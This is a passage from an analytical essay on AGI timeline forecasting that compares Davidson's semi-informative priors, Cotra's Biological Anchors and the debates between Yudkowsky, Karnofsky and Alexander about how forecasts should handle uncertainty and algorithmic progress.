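If 2026 ends without AGI in Davidson's sense, there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left until the end of 2036. The calendar version then gives lower chances:

| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036, from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, from the end of 2026 | Median wait from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 12% | 71 years |
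| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 169 years |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 369 years |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1,069 years |

Most of the drop occurs because less time is left. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next year barely changes, from 1/364 to 1/370. The median date moves more, from 2383 to 2395. Each year without AGI moves it two years later, because the remaining wait starts a year later and its median length grows by a year.

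The researcher-year version falls too, from 8% to about 5% if the field kept growing by 11% a year. In 2021, Davidson did a similar calculation for his full mixture and found that ruling out AGI by 2025 would cut the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

In the calendar version, a year without AGI is evidence for delay however much AI improved during that year. The person in isolation learns only that AGI has not arrived, and can't tell whether research stalled or nearly succeeded. Forecasters who follow AI have instead moved their forecasts earlier. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a shift over five years from mid-century towards the near term, with prediction markets and models based on computing trends now centred on the 2030s. They treat Davidson's prior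 as a check from outside the field that generally gives longer timelines.

Sarma and colleagues also explain why it is hard to turn progress into a date. A system that outperforms humans in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% require. This is a good reason to be unsure how much recent progress should change a forecast, but not to ignore that progress, as the calendar version does.

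Some critics reject Davidson's approach altogether. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* argued that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to give it a probability that bears on all later ones. The commenter also objected to assuming a constant chance of success, because thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb in centuries of trying, whereas by the late nineteenth century there were dozens of working designs. Another commenter replied that Edison found a good filament by testing thousands of plant materials, each about as likely to work as the next. The first commenter answered that Edison's tests took up only a small part of the time people spent trying to make a light bulb.

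I think the vagueness of "first trial" is a lesser problem, because a forecaster can restate the assumption as a 25% chance of AGI within a century of starting. The critic is right that the yearly chance can't have been constant from the beginning, and Davidson agrees. He also tried versions in which researchers must complete several independent tasks, so that the yearly chance starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. If the chance of AGI within the first century stays at about 25%, two tasks give a 5.4% chance by 2036 and a hundred tasks give 6.9%, compared with 4.2% for a single task. Davidson's forecast therefore stays low even without a constant yearly chance.

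But these results assume that the forecaster has no idea how many tasks remain. If the forecaster knew that AGI required three independent tasks, each still unsolved after 64 years of effort, Laplace's rule would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 0.8%. Knowing that only one easy task was left would raise it. Much of the disagreement about AGI is over what remains to be done, which Davidson deliberately leaves out.

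Davidson intends the prior as a starting point. Someone who arrives at 5% should then ask whether other evidence supports a higher or lower figure, and the more they trust that evidence, the less the prior should matter. In 2021 he thought that the limits of existing AI systems were a reason to lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, and that expert surveys were a reason to raise it for the coming decades.

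Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had earlier used a similar prior for a different question. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, explains in its announcement *New Paper* that they wanted to predict when we will have a clear idea of how much progress is still needed. They compared this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway instead of when it will take off. A prior based mainly on past failures suits this question better than the question of when AGI will arrive, because once we can see what remains, we have better evidence than past failures.

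Davidson's prior can also serve as the fallback for the forecaster who puts 80% on a model that spreads AGI evenly over the next 20 years. If the other 20% goes to the calendar version with f = 1/300 and 70 failures, the median moves from 10 years to 12.3 and the 90th percentile from 18 years to 369. Doubt about the model does make this forecast later, and someone who disagrees can dispute the historical evidence used to set f at 1/300.

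## Are a forecast's errors equally likely in both directions?

Mixing in a fallback usually moves the median. Forecasters who doubt their own work often keep the median where it is instead and widen the range on both sides. This assumes that their mistakes are as likely to have put AGI too late as too early, which applies the principle of indifference to the direction of an error rather than to dates.

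In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the character Humbali adopts a second estimate based on biology after the first has failed. He says that any new error is "just as likely to be in either possible direction", so one only needs to widen the interval. Yudkowsky thinks one can often tell the direction in advance. Bio Anchors is a good test of this, because Cotra published her assumptions in detail and we can now compare them with several years of data.

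### How Bio Anchors arrives at a date

In *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative AI. She estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a neural network that does as much. She lowered this requirement for later years to allow for better algorithms. In her model, hardware also gets cheaper and developers spend more, and the forecast date is when they can afford the required computation.

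Nobody knows which biological quantity is the right guide, so Cotra gave weight to six. These are the medians she assumed:

| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Time for the requirement to halve |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10^31 | 3 years |
| The human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years |
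| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^38 | 2 years |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 2 years |

Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations, a hundred thousand times less than the lowest of these. Weighting all six gave Cotra her median of 2052. She also tried more aggressive and more conservative assumptions, which gave medians of 2040 and 2090, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. So in calendar years, she left much more room for AGI to come later than her best guess than earlier.

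### Researchers find cheaper methods

Yudkowsky's main example is an estimate from around 2006. Somebody on the internet added up all the computation done by animal brains before modern humans appeared, got about 10^43 operations, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky says this estimate was predictably too high. Nobody outside a small group of researchers could have known that gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors, would need so much less computation than re-running evolution. But re-running evolution appealed to people only because it required no idea of how to design a mind. Researchers were going to learn something about designing minds, and they would then use whichever method they knew that needed the least computation.

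If you expect to lower your estimate as you learn more, you should lower it now. The resources required by the only method known today are closer to an upper limit than to a middle estimate of what will be needed.

Cotra had already allowed for this by assuming that the computation needed for a given task would halve every two to three years. Once a forecast includes an expected improvement, the remaining error could go either way, and a critic has to show that the allowance is too small. Yudkowsky tries to do so by applying the assumption to the past. It would mean that AI became only about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers in 2006 could have matched any 2021 result with fifty times the computation. He finds this absurd, since networks more than a few layers deep hardly worked in 2006. In his dialogue, Open Philanthropy answers that its model fits the past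 very well, but Yudkowsky leaves its explanation blank because he can't predict what it would be.

The dialogue's Open Philanthropy has a better objection. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match the brain's computation, which he put at 10^13 operations per second. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, but AGI did not follow. Open Philanthropy argues that knowledge was accumulating in 1988 too, so Yudkowsky would have had to tell Moravec to expect AGI before 2010. Yudkowsky replies that Moravec did overestimate the computation a mind needs, but that nobody can derive a date from this number without also knowing how fast knowledge grows and how much computation AGI requires at each level of knowledge.

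This is a fair answer, but it weakens his case against Bio Anchors. Estimates of the compute a known method needs tend to be too high, but a forecast date can still be too early if the forecaster leaves out an obstacle, as Moravec did with the compute needed for training.

Open Philanthropy then presents Yudkowsky with a dilemma. If Cotra's route to AGI would work, her forecast is informative because it gives a soft upper bound. AGI will probably arrive by the time that route becomes affordable, and quite possibly sooner. If the route might not work, the forecast is not a bound, but then Yudkowsky can't call it a predictable overestimate. He admits that "there's some justice to that". He maintains that Bio Anchors provides very little information about when AGI will arrive and, separately, that his own view of AI makes him think its dates are too late.

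The two claims are consistent. Someone can believe that a number drawn from a hat gives no information about a woman's height and also believe, having met her, that the number is too high. The second belief then rests entirely on having met her, and Yudkowsky says little about what his own view rests on. He suggests that anyone who insists on using biology should picture the computation needed for AGI falling over time from the amount evolution used towards the amount a single brain uses. On this picture, gradient descent had already reduced the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, and further large reductions were likely. He calls this "nothing but a clever argument" for people who are going to make the mistake anyway.

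He also mentions a correction in the opposite direction. In 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for AI to improve itself beyond human level. He has since noticed that events tend to come later than he expects, so he moves his forecasts a little later. This record gives him a reason to move them later rather than earlier, which a general worry about being wrong would not.

### Soft bounds and a burden of proof

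Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of Yudkowsky's criticism is aimed at assumptions Cotra didn't make. She wrote that by the time her route became affordable, somebody might well have built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one, which would make her dates too late. She also saw reasons they might be too early, such as a shortage of suitable training data or delays from testing and regulation. Weighing both, she treated the result as "a rough central estimate".

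Suppose Cotra's route to AGI has a 50% chance of being ready by 2052. If a second, independent route also has a 50% chance, the probability that at least one is ready by then is 75%. If instead her route also needs another ingredient, with an independent 50% chance of being available by then, the probability falls to 25%. Alternative routes make AGI earlier and extra requirements make it later, and there is no general reason for the two effects to cancel. Cotra made a judgement about their size instead of assuming that they cancel, though she admitted that she was combining many different considerations in her head.

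Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree more directly about whether the route would work. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4, which did not yet exist. Karnofsky thought something not too different from GPT would probably work, given enough computation and a few more decades of new ideas. This was why he considered Bio Anchors a soft upper bound.

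In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he gives transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-in-three chance by 2100. His median is later than Cotra's because he thinks people who predict such a large change bear a burden of proof, not because he wants more entropy. He says he would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which on most topics would mean a probability of 60–65%, but he lowers the figure to 50% because of that burden.

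That burden has the same effect as a prior. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Davidson's central forecast gives a 13% chance by 2060. Lowering 60–65% to 50% is equivalent to giving Davidson's forecast between 21% and 29% of the weight. If the fallback is instead the common intuition that transformative AI is nowhere near, and that intuition means a probability of zero by 2060, its weight is between 17% and 23%.

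So the burden of proof needs a defence like any other fallback. One defence, which is part of Davidson's case, is that few technologies have changed the world as much as AGI would. The common intuition is a weaker basis, since most people who share it have never studied the question. Applying the burden of proof also risks counting the same doubts twice. If Karnofsky's mild surprise already reflected how rarely such changes happen, he should not have lowered the number again.

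The phrase also blurs the difference between believing and acting. A court requires strong proof before convicting because it considers a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal. That is a reason to be careful about convicting, but it isn't evidence that the defendant is innocent. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply makes a similar point about AI, arguing that when people decide whether to prepare, the burden should fall on those who want to do nothing, because preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late.

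Karnofsky uses the burden of proof differently from how Humbali would. He says that if someone expects AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, Bio Anchors gives them no positive argument to change their mind. His only reply to them would be that he hasn't seen strong arguments for short timelines and that the burden of proof is theirs. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky therefore disagree little about how doubt should affect a forecast. Both think Yudkowsky need not move his towards 2050 merely because he could be wrong.

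### Whose opinion should count?

When his argument from entropy fails, Humbali says that Yudkowsky should still move at least a little towards what other people think. Yudkowsky asks which people, and whether he should poll everyone on Earth. Humbali is horrified by this suggestion. He means himself and the people he spends time with, especially those of slightly higher status, and he regards any other choice as special pleading.

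Open Philanthropy didn't argue this way either, but Yudkowsky had met one effective altruist who was puzzled, even offended, that he wasn't moving towards its forecasts.

Deferring to someone makes sense if they know things you don't. Their forecast is then evidence that can move yours in either direction. But you can easily count the same evidence too many times. If five colleagues all took their dates from Bio Anchors, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the report itself. A commenter on a later post by Yudkowsky, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), recalls a lot of deference to Open Philanthropy in some communities and "a ton of deference" to Yudkowsky in another. The commenter thinks both groups underestimate how much they defer.

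A good general forecasting record may not be enough either. Another commenter there compares Bio Anchors with the views of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. In 2020 Cotra expected developers to spend a billion dollars on a single training run by 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2030 to cost $100 million. Cotra was much closer, so moving towards the superforecasters' view would have made her forecast worse. A third commenter, who had commissioned forecasts of AI progress, found that almost everyone was surprised at first, but that the better forecasters adjusted quickly and were mostly well calibrated afterwards. This suggests looking at forecasters' recent record on AI.

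### How Bio Anchors has fared

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks Cotra was right about much, including the importance of computation and roughly how much developers would spend on it. But he concludes that a median in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", mainly because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra in effect assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. Data from the research group Epoch indicate 200%, which means that the same computation achieved three times as much each year as the year before.

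Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate an even faster rate of about sixfold a year. The differences are easier to see as the time it takes for the computation needed for a fixed task to halve:

| Source | Improvement per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 2 to 3 years |
| The study she mainly relied on | 1.7 times | 16 months |
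| Epoch's data, as used by Alexander | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 4.6 months |

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of six image-recognition models. By 2019, a model needed about 44 times less computation to match the best performance of 2012. She assumed slower progress than the study had found, because researchers could aim directly at a narrow image test but not at transformative AI, and because transformative AI might require progress on several problems at once. Her reasons were sensible, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that later research found faster improvement on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers had already found most of the savings. Cotra had said that she had done very little research on this part of the model and that readers might want to change it.

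Smaller errors in other parts of the model went in the same direction. Alexander says Cotra's combined numbers implied that effective computation (the amount available multiplied by how efficiently developers use it) would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of almost 700.

Forecasters who multiply several guesses together often hope that the errors will cancel. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) explains that this works when the errors are in random directions. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, the answer will typically be off by a factor of about 4.7 if the directions are random, but by a factor of 32 if they are all the same. The essay argues that averaging estimates doesn't help either if the method that produced them is faulty, and it treats the evolution estimate as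 a warning sign because nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in it. Alexander is less worried because keeping only the most plausible estimate, which is in the middle, barely changes the forecast.

Uncertainty about the growth rate would have raised the probability of early dates in Cotra's forecast, even if her estimate was as likely to be too high as too low. At 3.6 times a year, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years. It takes 11 years if the exponential growth rate is twice as high and 43 if it is half as high. If the two errors are equally likely, the median stays at 22 years, but the forecast now gives real weight to arrival in half the time. Alexander quotes a similar criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who considered the model overconfident because Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as algorithmic progress.

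Changing the inputs could also move the median a long way. Kokotajlo says he once replaced the numbers he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious. He says that if one model can produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, people are probably starting from an intuition and choosing inputs to match. Kokotajlo replies that using the model changed his intuitions, though he grants that people often fit models to what they already believe.

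Yudkowsky seems to have been right that Bio Anchors' dates were too late, but his reasons have a mixed record. He expected a new method to make Cotra's calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened, because AI has improved mainly through more computation and better algorithms of the kind she described. Yudkowsky's suspicion about GPT models has also held up poorly. Although nobody has run exactly the experiment he described, and developers have changed how they train models, systems descended from GPT went well beyond GPT-4. According to Alexander, by February 2026 they could do most tasks that take a person seconds, were working through tasks that take hours, and were close to managing a full day's work.

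*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that letting models do much more computation while answering a question, which became common around 2024, is exactly the kind of new method Yudkowsky meant. Alexander, however, considers that change too small to account for Cotra's error. He credits Yudkowsky with a different argument, that either existing methods would reach AGI quickly or people would look for better ones and probably find them before the 2050s. This argument didn't depend on knowing which would happen.

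### Current forecasts

AGI has not arrived, so Cotra's dates can't yet be fully judged. Alexander describes a discussion in which most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and later dates come mainly from people who expect current methods to fail. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's later update of Bio Anchors and got 2030. The AI company Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* puts the chance of that at around 6%.

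Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and Alexander suspects that it is earlier now. Karnofsky has moved further. In 2021 he wrote that he would struggle to understand anyone who gave transformative AI more than a 50% chance by 2036. In December 2025, replying to Yudkowsky's post, he put the chance above 50% by about 2031. He still defends his earlier decisions, because he thought even a 10% chance by 2036 was enough to justify urgent work.

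Others have changed their forecasts less. One commenter on the same post still gives a median of around 2045 for transformative AI under Cotra's definition, which requires AI to make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today.

Yudkowsky still gives no median. He summarises his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", and adds that he called her dates too late only because people insisted he name a direction. A commenter objects that he has implied dates of his own. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet, not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030.
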